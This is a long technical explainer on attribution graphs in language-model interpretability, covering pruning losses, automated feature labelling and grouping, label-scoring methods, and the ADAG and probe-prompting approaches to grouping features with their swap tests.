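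Some of the loss comes from features that are weak alone but matter in combination. Chen and colleagues describe a feature in Llama-3.2 (1B) that responds to tokens beginning with J and fell just below the pruning cutoff. It strengthens a later feature for given names, and the model handles names like "Jacob" better when both are present. Moving such features up the ranking made 50 nodes about as good as 75 on the name task. It made no difference with 200 nodes, so the extra computation is worthwhile mainly for very small budgets.

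### What a pruned graph hides

A similar problem arises when a node has many weak inputs. Suppose a Texas feature gets an input of 2 from one Dallas feature and 0.05 from each of forty other features. Together the forty supply half of the total input, but each supplies only 1.25 percent, so pruning may remove them all. A reader would then see only the Dallas feature and might report that it completely explains the Texas feature.

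Deleting error nodes saves tokens, but it can make a feature look fully explained when, for example, a third of its input came from an error node. It is better to combine the error nodes for each target into a single entry.

A pruned graph shows only some of the inhibition in the model. An active feature that lowers the score of "Austin" can stay in the graph with its negative edge, but a feature that other features have kept inactive never appears, whatever the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name.

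The graph doesn't show how attention patterns are computed, so a node that matters mainly through its effect on attention gets a low influence score and is likely to be pruned early. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects attention. A higher threshold might keep such a node, but its edges still wouldn't show its effect on attention.

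### Reporting the omitted share

A reader that sees no edge between two nodes cannot tell whether the effect was absent or the edge was pruned. The text should therefore include, for each node, how much of its input is missing. A script can calculate this from the complete graph because a node's incoming edges add up to its total input. The text should list the omitted positive and negative inputs separately, since +40 and −38 would otherwise add up to 2 and make the omission look small. The two numbers take perhaps ten tokens per node, or 2,200 tokens for 220 nodes, which is about 2 percent of a 100,000-token budget.

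*DifFRACT* similarly puts features that the program found but did not trace further into "truncation error" nodes, which keeps their combined effect visible. It measures the graph's quality by the gap that pruning then leaves between a node's input and the sum of its edges.

The reader needs to know the two thresholds, whether the graph reached the limit on feature nodes, and its completeness and replacement scores. In the small Dallas example, a node threshold of 0.7 removes the Dallas feature and its shortcut. A reader who saw only the pruned graph would conclude that all the support for the answer went through Texas. If the text lists an omitted input of +1 to "Austin", the reader can tell that some of the support came from a source outside the pruned graph, and can ask for that source.

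The same information would help with the one prompt in Patel and colleagues' test whose pruned graph had no feature for the middle step. A reader that knows the graph was pruned at a threshold of 0.4 can recommend a larger graph before concluding that the target model skipped the step.

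## Can a language model label the features and group them from the labels?

The features left after pruning still need labels. Patel and colleagues had a language model write the labels and then group the labelled features into supernodes, a job people otherwise do by hand. This worked well on prompts like the Dallas one and badly on arithmetic, but the supernodes scored well on both.

### The evidence behind a label

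The language model that writes the labels (the labeller) gets the same evidence as a person: the passages that most activate the feature, with the strongest tokens marked, and the feature's top logits (the tokens it most promotes). Researchers find the passages by running the target model over a large collection of text and recording the feature's activation on every token.

The top logits come from the weights of the transcoder and the target model. An active feature adds a vector d to the model's internal state, scaled by its activation. The model calculates the logit of each token v with another vector, u_v. The feature's direct effect on that logit is therefore roughly proportional to

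d · u_v

The calculation leaves out everything later layers do with the feature, so it tends to be most informative near the end of the model.

Ameisen and colleagues found input features and output features easiest to label. Input features respond to particular tokens and are common in early layers, while output features promote particular tokens and are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and to label these the researchers also looked at the features they connect to. They sometimes started from an automatic label but generally found human labels more reliable.

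### Why "Texas" and "say Texas" must stay apart

A "Texas" feature represents the state, and it can contribute to later features for the capital, the governor or other facts about Texas. A "say Texas" feature makes the word "Texas" more likely as the next token. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" is a step towards "Austin", whereas "say Texas" supports the competing answer "Texas". The edges of a supernode containing both features would mix these effects, and steering it would change both at once.

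"Capital" and "say a capital" differ in the same way. In the Dallas graph of Lindsey and colleagues, "capital" promotes "say a capital", which promotes "say Austin". Suppressing "say a capital" made Claude 3.5 Haiku output something other than a capital, while suppressing the Dallas features made it name the capitals of other states. If "capital" and "say a capital" shared a box, the edge between them would disappear, and a reader could not see where the model goes from representing the question to preparing an answer.

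The marked tokens usually show which kind a feature is. If they are content words such as "Texas", the feature probably represents that concept. If they are words such as "in" or "of" and a place name often follows them, it is probably a "say a place" feature. The table gives some of the labels Patel and colleagues got for the Dallas prompt.

| Label | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (state) | "Texas" and places in Texas | "Texas", "TX", "Texan" |
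| Dallas (city) | "Dallas" and local names | Not given |
| capital (economics) | "capital" in texts about finance | Not given |
| say capital city | "in", "from", "the" before places | "Washington", "Beijing", "Canberra" |
| say "governor" | State names and state officials | "governor" |

The boundary takes some judgement. The "Texas (state)" feature also promotes the word "Texas", and the "governor" feature is active on content words. Patel and colleagues tell the labeller to use "say" only when the evidence for it is consistent. A feature's layer is another clue. Birardi found that "say X" features had a mean layer of 16.4, compared with 6.3 for features that carried over when the prompt named a different place or person.

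### Neuronpedia's concise labels

Older labelling methods often missed "say X" features because they showed the labeller only the passages and tokens on which the feature was most active. In June 2025, Lin introduced a method that also provides the top logits and a list of the tokens that immediately follow the most active ones. If the labeller finds a pattern in that list, it answers "say" followed by the pattern. According to the method's settings page on Neuronpedia, *np_max-act-logits*, the labeller receives the top ten logits and passages of 24 tokens around the peak, and the method aims to replicate the labels in Anthropic's attribution graphs.

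Lin gives an example for each kind of evidence. The top logits of feature 5943 in layer 21 are all cities. The older method gave a mix of locations, political words and code, and the new one gave "cities". The top logits of feature 14110 in layer 20 are unrelated to the right answer, but the token after the peak is always "8". The older method gave "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the labeller, and the new one gave "say 8".

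The new labels are also short, which saves tokens in a serialized graph. One feature's label went from a 23-word description to "sounds". Lin warns that the method may miss subtle patterns across longer passages, though he had not yet found an example. Neuronpedia ran the method on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma-2 (2B), so labels in earlier layers may come from a different method.

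Labels also depend on which model writes them. Neuronpedia's list of recent results includes a feature that Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled "con" and GPT-4.1 nano labelled "science/tech". The passage shown for it contains the word "non-consecutively" in a description of a medical study, so Gemini apparently described part of a word and GPT-4.1 nano described the topic of the text.

Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes a newer method that gives the labeller fewer instructions and relies more on its intelligence. Its recent labels include "study what" and "addresses specific topics", from which a reader would learn almost nothing. Once, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite found no clear pattern and returned hundreds of words of unfinished reasoning, which the site stored as the label. A script that builds a graph for a reader should reject labels above a set length, and the instructions should let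 the labeller answer that it found no pattern.

### Grouping the features in three phases

Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, both to label the features and to group them. Besides the five passages and the promoted and suppressed tokens for each feature, it sees the prompt that produced the graph. It returns a name of one to five words and a brief elaboration, 10 to 35 words in total. The grouping then has three phases:

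1. GPT-5 mini gets the descriptions of the 50 most influential features. It proposes named supernodes, assigns features to them and leaves irrelevant features ungrouped.
2. It gets the remaining features in batches of 50, along with the current list of supernodes. It assigns each feature to one of them or leaves it ungrouped, and only rarely creates a new supernode.
3. It reviews the whole grouping, merges supernodes that mean the same thing, moves misplaced features and removes supernodes that have no clear connection to the prompt.

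In all three phases, it also receives the prompt and the target model's three most likely next tokens. It is instructed not to merge "say X" with X, and to leave features for grammar and punctuation ungrouped unless the prompt is about them.

Batching keeps each call small. Fifty descriptions contain at most 1,750 words, or about 2,500 tokens. Each call also includes the instructions and the list of supernodes. A graph with 585 features needs one call for the first phase, 11 for the second and one for the third. Only the last call grows with the graph, because it includes every supernode and its members.

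All 585 descriptions would take fewer than 30,000 tokens, so they would fit in one call to most current models. Batching lets GPT-5 mini group a few features at a time and base the supernodes on the most influential ones, but a concept found only among weaker features may never get its own supernode. On 15 test graphs, including all features instead of the top 50 raised the average number of grouped features from 27 to 208, but the average number of supernodes rose only from 7.1 to 8.3.

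Labelling and grouping a graph of 40 to 80 features takes about 34,000 input tokens and 13,000 output tokens and costs around 5 cents. A graph of about 585 features takes 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens and costs around 60 cents. None of this uses the reader's context window, because it is done before the reader starts. Eight supernodes with one link between each pair would take about 740 tokens, at the 40 tokens per node and 15 per link assumed earlier. However, that text would leave out the roughly 377 features that GPT-5 mini did not group, so a script should still report how much input they supply.

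### Comparison with human annotators

Patel and colleagues compared their supernodes with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. The prompts include analogies, small sums and sentences in French and Spanish. For every supernode, a language model wrote a description based on its members' labels, and a judge model then took two tests:

- In feature detection, the judge sees ten feature descriptions and has to find the one that belongs to the supernode.
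- In text detection, it sees ten passages and has to find the five that activate features in the supernode.

| Supernodes from | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Supernodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 89 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 | 8.3 |
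| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

GPT-5 mini's lead over people in feature detection is probably smaller than it looks. The nine wrong options in each question come from the ungrouped features of the same graph. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so the rest may include another Texas feature that fits the "Texas" supernode just as well, and a judge that picks it is marked wrong. Once GPT-5 mini has sorted every feature, few such features remain among the wrong options. This would explain why its score stays between 81 and 83 percent for the top 50 to 200 features and then rises to 93.4 percent when it sorts all of them.

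The test also favours groups based on descriptions, because the judge reads descriptions. People may instead group features by their role in the graph. For example, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features for the word "digital" because only the word's first letter mattered in a prompt about an acronym. In text detection, which uses the original passages, the human and automatic supernodes do about equally well.

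GPT-5 mini was also the judge in these tests and might have preferred its own groups. But the automatic supernodes still led in feature detection when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash (93.3 to 65.7 percent) or Claude Haiku 4.5 (84.9 to 58.3 percent). The results are good evidence that GPT-5 mini's groups are as coherent as human-made ones, but they don't show whether the groups explain the target model's answer.

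### Finding the middle step

The 100 prompts about capitals are a more direct test, because each has a known middle step, such as Texas for Dallas. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained a suitable feature, but GPT-5 mini failed to group it. The pruned graph for the third prompt, mentioned earlier, had no such feature.

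Patel and colleagues then steered the supernodes they had found. Setting the features to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it, including on prompts that the target model had answered wrongly. This shows that the features affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the supernodes are named correctly, since suppressing features for US states in general might also make "Austin" less likely. Swapping in another state's features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with California, is a stricter test of the names.

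GPT-5 mini can also produce the fact that Dallas is in Texas from its training, and its input includes the prompt both when it labels features and when it groups them. Its instructions are to take group names only from the feature descriptions, but nothing enforces this, so the result needs the same controls for prior knowledge as a reader's answer. The instructions also suit this kind of prompt unusually well, since they give "say California" as an example of a good name and recommend keeping groups for neighbouring states. The 97 percent figure may therefore be too high for other subjects.

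Patel and colleagues repeated the test with the target model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. GPT-5 mini grouped only 22 percent of the neurons, compared with 60 percent of the features, probably because many neurons don't correspond to a clear concept. For the prompt about Burlington, it found a Vermont supernode among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

### Searching 1,000 graphs

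Labelling costs a few cents per graph, so researchers can search for interesting graphs without knowing in advance what to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, which would cost roughly $50 at the price given above. People would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to do the same work. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, then rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as whether it contained a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers used the ratings to narrow the 1,000 graphs to 10, and found two of those interesting.

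One prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the target model completed with "Fork". The graph had supernodes for rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may already have been preparing to name a river. The other prompt was about a film that won an Academy Award for "Best", and its graph had a separate supernode for each of several award categories.

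These are leads for further work, since Patel and colleagues report no steering for either graph. They also reviewed only the 10 selected graphs, so nobody knows how many of the other 990 are interesting. GPT-5.4 judged the graphs by their supernode names and a sample of feature descriptions, so a vague label could have kept a good graph from being selected.

### Where the labels were too coarse

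Arithmetic shows how this can happen. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path computes the last digit from 6 and 9, others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, changing only the last digit.

Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 supernodes. Only 12 named a step in the arithmetic. Sixty-five percent named tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29 percent were some version of "say a number". A reader could tell from these supernodes that the model read some digits and wrote a number, but that is already clear from the prompt.

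The five passages are a likely cause. In ordinary text, a feature that helps with sums may be most active on years or prices, and GPT-5 mini did produce supernodes such as "year digits". Ameisen and colleagues labelled their arithmetic features by plotting each one's activity over all two-digit additions, so giving the labeller examples from the task might help. The transcoders for Gemma-2 (2B) may also separate the steps less clearly than those for the models in the well-studied examples.

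The method also ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and all the edges. Two features with the same label go into the same supernode even if one supports the answer and the other opposes it. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. A script could check both from the edges. Other methods group features by measured behaviour from the start. For example, *ADAG* (2026) uses the inputs that drive each feature and the outputs it contributes to.

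### What a bad label does to the reader's conclusions

A vague label can remove a whole step from the explanation. In the small Dallas example used for pruning, the Texas feature supports "Austin" with a weight of 6, and the Dallas feature supports it with a weight of 1. If the labeller calls both features "place names", they end up in one supernode with an edge of 7 to "Austin", and the edge from Dallas to Texas no longer appears in the graph. A reader would conclude that the model went straight from a place name to the answer. Checking the edge weights would not reveal the mistake, because they are all correct.

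A correct label can also mislead. The feature labelled "capital (economics)" responds to "capital" in texts about finance. On the Dallas prompt, it is presumably active only because the prompt contains that word, but a reader might report that the model considered the financial meaning. The third phase partly addresses this by renaming such groups "capital (general)".

Mistakes like these are hard to undo after grouping because the reader sees the supernode's name instead of the evidence. Keeping the longer descriptions helps a little. For 220 features, at up to 45 tokens each, they would take about 10,000 tokens, a tenth of a 100,000-token budget.

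### Would a detection score reveal a bad label?

For single features, the judge picked the right description out of ten 79.9 percent of the time and the right passages 85.4 percent of the time. Such tests should catch a plainly wrong label, such as "music" for a Texas feature, but they are less useful for catching vague ones. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, the supernodes scored 87 percent in feature detection and 70 percent in text detection, even though almost none were labeled with a step in the calculation.

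A vague label can score well because it is true. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reproduce a layer's activations instead of computing an MLP's output from its input. Of the 722, 82.1 percent shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". That label may accurately predict when each of the 101 is active, but it doesn't distinguish them from one another.

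McCann proposes a test that compares similar features. For two features that are often active on the same texts, the test uses one text that activates only the first and one that activates only the second. The judge then decides which text better fits the first feature's label. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 50 percent. Testing a feature against eight others, with four pairs of texts each, takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. For a graph, it would make sense to test only the distinctions that matter, such as the one between Texas and Dallas.

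Confusing "Texas" with "say Texas" is also hard to detect. A "say Texas" feature is active just before the word "Texas", so its passages are about Texas and would seem to fit either label. Fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label, should be better at detecting this confusion. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that a low fuzzing score with a high detection score may mean the label captures the general context but misses a pattern in the tokens.

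Fuzzing has problems too. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In most of the passages that activated a feature, the activation peaked exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.8 percent for the language-model judges (averaged over the "yes" and "no" cases, with marks that Chen had to reconstruct). The judges rarely seemed to follow this cue. Still, a high score is evidence for a label only if it falls when the judge is given another feature's label.

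The scores also depend on which passages a test uses. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that detection was the most stable of four scores and that fuzzing was unreliable under every change they tried. But when they drew new passages, stable differences between features accounted for only 18 percent of the variation even in detection scores in one model, and 7 percent in another. The ten best features in one draw were no more likely than chance to be among the ten best in the next. An average over hundreds of labels may therefore be informative, but a designer can't use single scores to decide which labels in a graph to distrust.

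Kim and colleagues compare labels from three different models and treat disagreement as a sign that a feature deserves a closer look. This is practical for every feature in a pruned graph, but the three models can share a bias, so the system also shows a person the original passages. A model reading the graph can also check the passages for the features its explanation depends on. At the earlier figure of 1,200 tokens per feature, checking ten features would take about 12,000 tokens.

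## Can features be grouped by what they do instead of by their labels?

Two methods group features by measured behaviour and name the groups afterwards. *ADAG* compares features by the prompt words that drive them and the answers they promote. Probe prompting, by Birardi and Paulo, compares how features respond to a few short test sentences. Both methods separate some features that a vague label would merge, but both also merge some that a reader needs to see separately.

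### Locality bias

A feature's label is based on passages and top logits that describe the feature at a single position. *ADAG* calls this locality bias. The words that drive a feature can be much earlier in the text, and its effects can come much later. On the Dallas prompt, a feature on the word "capital" helps produce an answer six tokens later.

To measure the problem, the researchers picked 128 neurons from each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model and traced what drove them on the passages that activated them most. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. The researchers also found that, more than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a next token was at an earlier position. A labeller is given some earlier text in each passage, but no information about which of those words mattered.

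### Attribution profiles

ADAG replaces this evidence with an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each feature and prompt:

Attr(i) = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

Contrib(j) = m × ∂y_j/∂m

Here m is the feature's activation, x_i is the vector for token i of the prompt, and y_j is the logit of candidate next token j. Attr(i) is the part of the activation that comes from token i, and Contrib(j) is the part of candidate j's logit that comes from the feature. Both numbers include indirect routes through other features, unlike an edge in the graph. The derivatives are taken with attention patterns and other nonlinear steps held fixed, as in an ordinary attribution graph.

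The researchers used MLP neurons as their features, so they needed no transcoder and their graphs have no error nodes. The profiles would work with transcoder features too. These profiles leave out the start-of-text marker, which accounts for most of the input attribution in later layers.

In the small Dallas example from the section on pruning, F1 (Texas) adds 6 to the logit of "Austin" and F2 subtracts 3. F3 (Dallas) adds 1 directly and another 1.5 by supplying a quarter of F1's input, for a total of 2.5. The input to all three features traces back entirely to the token "Dallas".

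### Similarity and clustering

For each prompt, ADAG compares two features by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 for proportional lists, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Call the result a for the input attributions and c for the output contributions. ADAG sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

It then averages over all prompts whose graphs contain both features. If no graph does, the similarity is 0.

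The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. Two features therefore count as similar only if both their causes and their effects are similar. In the small example, F1 and F2 have the same cause but opposite effects (a = 1, c = −1), so their similarity is 0 and they stay in separate groups.

F1 and F3, however, have a similarity of 1, so ADAG would put the Texas feature and the Dallas feature in one group. The example exaggerates the problem, because with one token and one candidate answer a cosine can only be 1 or −1. But a profile records only where an effect starts and ends. If Dallas features influence the answer mainly by activating Texas features, the two kinds have nearly the same profile, and grouping them hides the middle step. Adding prompts about Houston would help only indirectly, because Dallas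 features are presumably inactive there and the average skips prompts where either feature is inactive.

Spectral clustering turns the similarities into groups:

1. Write the similarities as a matrix S, and put the sum of each row on the diagonal of a second matrix D.
2. Calculate L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2).
3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. They give each feature k coordinates, and similar features end up close together.
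4. Split the points into k groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and keeps adjusting the centres.

A person has to choose k. The researchers used 64 for a set of questions about state capitals and 256 for addition problems. Every feature gets a group, whereas GPT-5 mini can leave features ungrouped when it groups them by label.

They compared several clustering methods on the capitals questions. In the table, an opposed pair is two neurons in the same group that push every candidate answer in opposite directions. Size variation is the standard deviation of group sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when features are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

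| Method | Opposed pairs, 16 groups | Opposed pairs, 64 groups | Size variation, 64 groups | Silhouette, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| ADAG with an ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 14.4% | 10.3% | 4.16 | 0.02 |
| Ward clustering on the joined profiles | 14.6% | 12.4% | 5.18 | −0.05 |
| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | 20.2% | 22.5% | 7.12 | −0.18 |

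The harmonic mean accounts for only a small part of the gain, since the ordinary mean also does well. The scaling by D in step 2 matters more. Without it, the harmonic version has 11.7 percent opposed pairs with 64 groups. The opposed-pair measure is lenient, because a pair that agrees on one candidate and disagrees on the other four does not count as opposed. The silhouette score of 0.19 means that the groups overlap considerably.

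### Describing the groups

ADAG describes each group's inputs and outputs separately. It first averages the profiles of the group's neurons. A language model called the explainer then receives the prompts with the most influential tokens marked and writes a description. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and the unmarked prompts and predicts each token's attribution. ADAG scores the description by the correlation between the predicted and true attributions, and keeps the best of several attempts.

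For outputs, the two models use candidate next tokens and contributions scaled from −10 to 10. The explainer can therefore use candidate answers that the target model did not give, such as "Texas" or "Oklahoma" on the Dallas question. Stored passages don't contain that information.

The researchers tested the descriptions on eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question. For inputs, an expert's descriptions scored 0.779 on average and the language model's scored 0.774. For outputs, the expert's scored 0.648 and the language model's 0.812. The test favours the language model, which could make 20 attempts and keep the highest-scoring one. The language model did poorly on the inputs of "say Austin", a group that matters for this prompt, scoring 0.437 against the expert's 0.665.

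Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 shortens each group's two descriptions to a name of one to three words. It receives all the groups at once so it can give them different names. It also marks groups that suppress something, as in "not[southern capitals]". The names are less reliable than the groups. The same group appears as "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's tables and as "state tokens" in another. The input description for the group named "Dallas Texas" lists "hard drinks", "visited" and "Virginia Beach" alongside Dallas.

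A designer could therefore list the strongest entries of each profile next to the group's name, for example that "Dallas" drives the group and that the group promotes "Austin". At perhaps 20 tokens per group, this would add about 1,300 tokens for 64 groups.

### What happens when a group is switched off

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a 96.5 percent probability. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowers this to 52.7 percent and raises "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Without the "capital city first token" group, the model gives "Texas" a 93.4 percent probability, as if it had identified the state but not its capital.

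These effects are specific, since switching off any one of 22 of the 25 groups with reported results on this question left "Austin" between 94 and 99 percent. A reader could safely focus on the other three, although some of the 22 may be backups for one another. The test does not separate Dallas from Texas, because one group's name includes both.

A question about Savannah is more useful for testing a reader, because knowing geography isn't enough to predict which part of the model causes its mistake. The model wrongly prefers "Georgia" to "Atlanta", by roughly 63 to 34 percent. Switching off a group of features named "state name bias" reverses the order, putting "Atlanta" at 43.6 percent and "Georgia" at 34.0 percent.

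On the larger Qwen3 32B, the Dallas answer depends on a group named "Sacramento S-capitals". Switching it off lowers the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 percent to 1 percent. *ADAG* treats the group as a general one for capitals, so a reader relying on the name would probably dismiss one of the most important parts of the graph.

ADAG's groups for arithmetic had more specific names than the groups made from labels, though the target model was different. ADAG traced 10,000 additions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found groups such as "sums near 42" and "correct even sums". But for 18 + 24, neither switching off nor doubling any single group changed the answer, and "42" always kept at least 70 percent. The model probably combines many weak rules, so testing one group at a time would not show which of them matter. The researchers also used ADAG to find groups that make the model more or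 less likely to give harmful medical advice.

### Probe prompting

Probe prompting starts from an ordinary attribution graph, made with cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 (2B). A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short test sentences about them. For the Dallas prompt, these include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The target model processes each sentence, and a script records every feature's activation on every token.

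The script condenses the activations into a signature for each feature. The signature covers how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, and how concentrated its activity is. It also records whether the peaks are on content words, such as "Texas", or on function words, such as "is" and "the". Fixed rules then assign one of four roles:

| Role | Behaviour in the test sentences | Example of a name |
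|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word | Texas |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Hopper |
| Relationship | Active across much of the sentence | (capital) related |
| Say X | Peaks on function words near X, in later layers | Say (Austin) |

In Birardi's early description of the method, a "say X" feature had to peak on function words in at least half of the sentences, with a consistency of at least 0.90, and be in layer 7 or later. To find X, the script searches up to seven tokens from the peak for a content word. It looks forwards from "is" or "the" and backwards from "of". Features with the same role and the same name then form a supernode. The method selected 458 features from the Dallas graph and grouped them into eight supernodes, with "Texas" and "Say (Texas)" in separate ones.

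The test sentences help interpret feature 74108 of layer 20. On the Dallas prompt, it peaks on "is", so it might just detect that word. In the test sentences, it also peaks on "as" and "the", and most strongly just before "capital city". Its name under the rules is therefore "Say (capital)". That name may be too literal, because the feature also peaks just before "Austin". "Say a capital city" would probably be better, but names under the rules come from single words.

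Small changes to the rules have little effect. When Birardi and Paulo moved each main cutoff by 10 percent, at most 1.5 percent of features changed role. The four roles are still a simplification, since clustering the same signatures without the rules gave 8 to 13 groups. The dictionary role in particular seems to mix two kinds of feature. The rules also depend on lists of function words, so they failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French words to the lists.

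### Swapping one answer for another

The strongest evidence for these groups comes from the swaps mentioned in the section on pruning, in which Birardi and Paulo suppress the features behind one answer and amplify those behind another. A swap succeeds if the new answer appears in the model's next few words. The full paper reports 44,596 interventions, while *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the abstract on the ICML conference site, gives 45,596.

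One control replaces the chosen features with the same number of random features from the same layers. The other takes the most influential features in each graph until their total influence matches that of the chosen features.

| Prompts about | Pairs | Features chosen by probe prompting | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
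| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The result for painters is inconclusive because the influence control covered only 56 of the pairs, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

The first column of percentages overstates how well the method works without tuning. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups (the city, the state, the capital, each pair of these, and all three) and counted the best one. They also adjusted the strength if a swap failed. They made the same adjustment for the controls but did not try the seven combinations. With one fixed combination, state plus capital, the success rate for US capitals was 43.6 percent, still far above the rate for random features, which was 4.6 percent by the higher of the paper's two figures.

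A further control suggests that the group names matter, not just the number of attempts. On the 49 swaps with Dallas as the target, the features that people had pinned on Neuronpedia worked for 38 states, almost as many as the 40 for probe prompting. When the researchers shuffled the group names but kept the same features, none of the swaps worked, although they again tried all seven combinations. The human groups were also much smaller, which leaves a reader with fewer features to check. A swap amplified 4 features on average, compared with 97 for probe prompting.

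Suppressing an answer was far easier than replacing it. In the swaps between US capitals, random features removed the original answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the chosen features. This supports the earlier point that a drop in the probability of "Austin" is weak evidence for a group's name unless other groups of similar size have little effect. In ADAG's Dallas result, most groups barely changed the answer, which provides that comparison.

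Some failures suggest that the feature groups were mislabeled. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The features in the "Kansas" group apparently represented cities in the state. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, amplifying the "company" features produced "Rift", a product name, instead of the founder's name.

### What the revised version changed

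Birardi's first version, from November 2025, had no interventions. It compared probe prompting with two simple clustering methods on a single graph about Michael Jordan. Features in the same group shared their peak token more often with probe prompting (0.425) than with clustering by cosine similarity (0.183). This result was close to guaranteed, since probe prompting uses peak tokens to form its groups. The revised version, from June 2026, adds the swaps, the controls and the three subjects other than capitals.

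The features also appear less stable than the first version suggested. In that version, 64 percent of 39 features carried over from the Dallas prompt to the Oakland prompt. Birardi and Paulo now report that these two prompts are unusually similar, at about the 93rd percentile of US pairs, and that the average is 10 to 15 percentage points lower.

When a feature appeared in two graphs about capitals, it had the same name or an appropriate counterpart, such as "Say (Sacramento)" for "Say (Austin)", 93 percent of the time. In graphs about books, 40 percent of the names were inconsistent, possibly because the script handles literary names badly. A reader that compares two graphs should match features by number as well as by name.

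### Choosing a method

| | Grouping from labels | ADAG | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input besides the graph | Stored passages and top logits | A set of similar prompts | Four or five test sentences |
| Extra runs of the target model | None | Tracing every prompt in the set | One for each sentence |
| Reported cost | 5 to 60 cents per graph | About 9 GPU-seconds to trace a prompt, plus the descriptions | 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU per graph |
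| What decides the groups | A language model's judgement | Similarity scores and a chosen number of groups | Fixed rules |
| Features it may wrongly merge | Those with the same vague label | Successive steps towards the same answer | Those that peak on the same word |

Grouping by labels is the easiest method to apply to an unfamiliar prompt. Probe prompting would take 230 to 400 GPU-hours for the 1,000 Wikipedia passages that Patel and colleagues searched. ADAG would first need a set of comparable prompts for each passage, and it is often unclear what those would be. ADAG makes more sense for questions about a family of prompts, such as why a model gets some capitals wrong. The figure of 9 GPU-seconds comes from the addition prompts, which took about six hours on four GPUs.

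Probe prompting is the easiest to audit because a person can trace each feature's role to the cutoff that determined it and change the rule. With ADAG, a person can look up why two neurons have a high similarity, but it is harder to follow how the similarities produce the groups, and changing k changes the groups. When a language model groups features by their labels, a person can read the descriptions and disagree, but there is no rule to inspect.

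Nobody has tested the three methods against each other. Patel and colleagues ran their method on neuron graphs built with ADAG, but did not compare its groups with ADAG's. *ADAG* compares only clustering algorithms, and Birardi and Paulo list the lack of a rival grouping method as a limitation. All three use questions about capitals, but their main results measure different things: finding a group for the right state, lowering the probability of an answer, and replacing one answer with another. The swap test would work with any grouping, so it could serve as a common measure.

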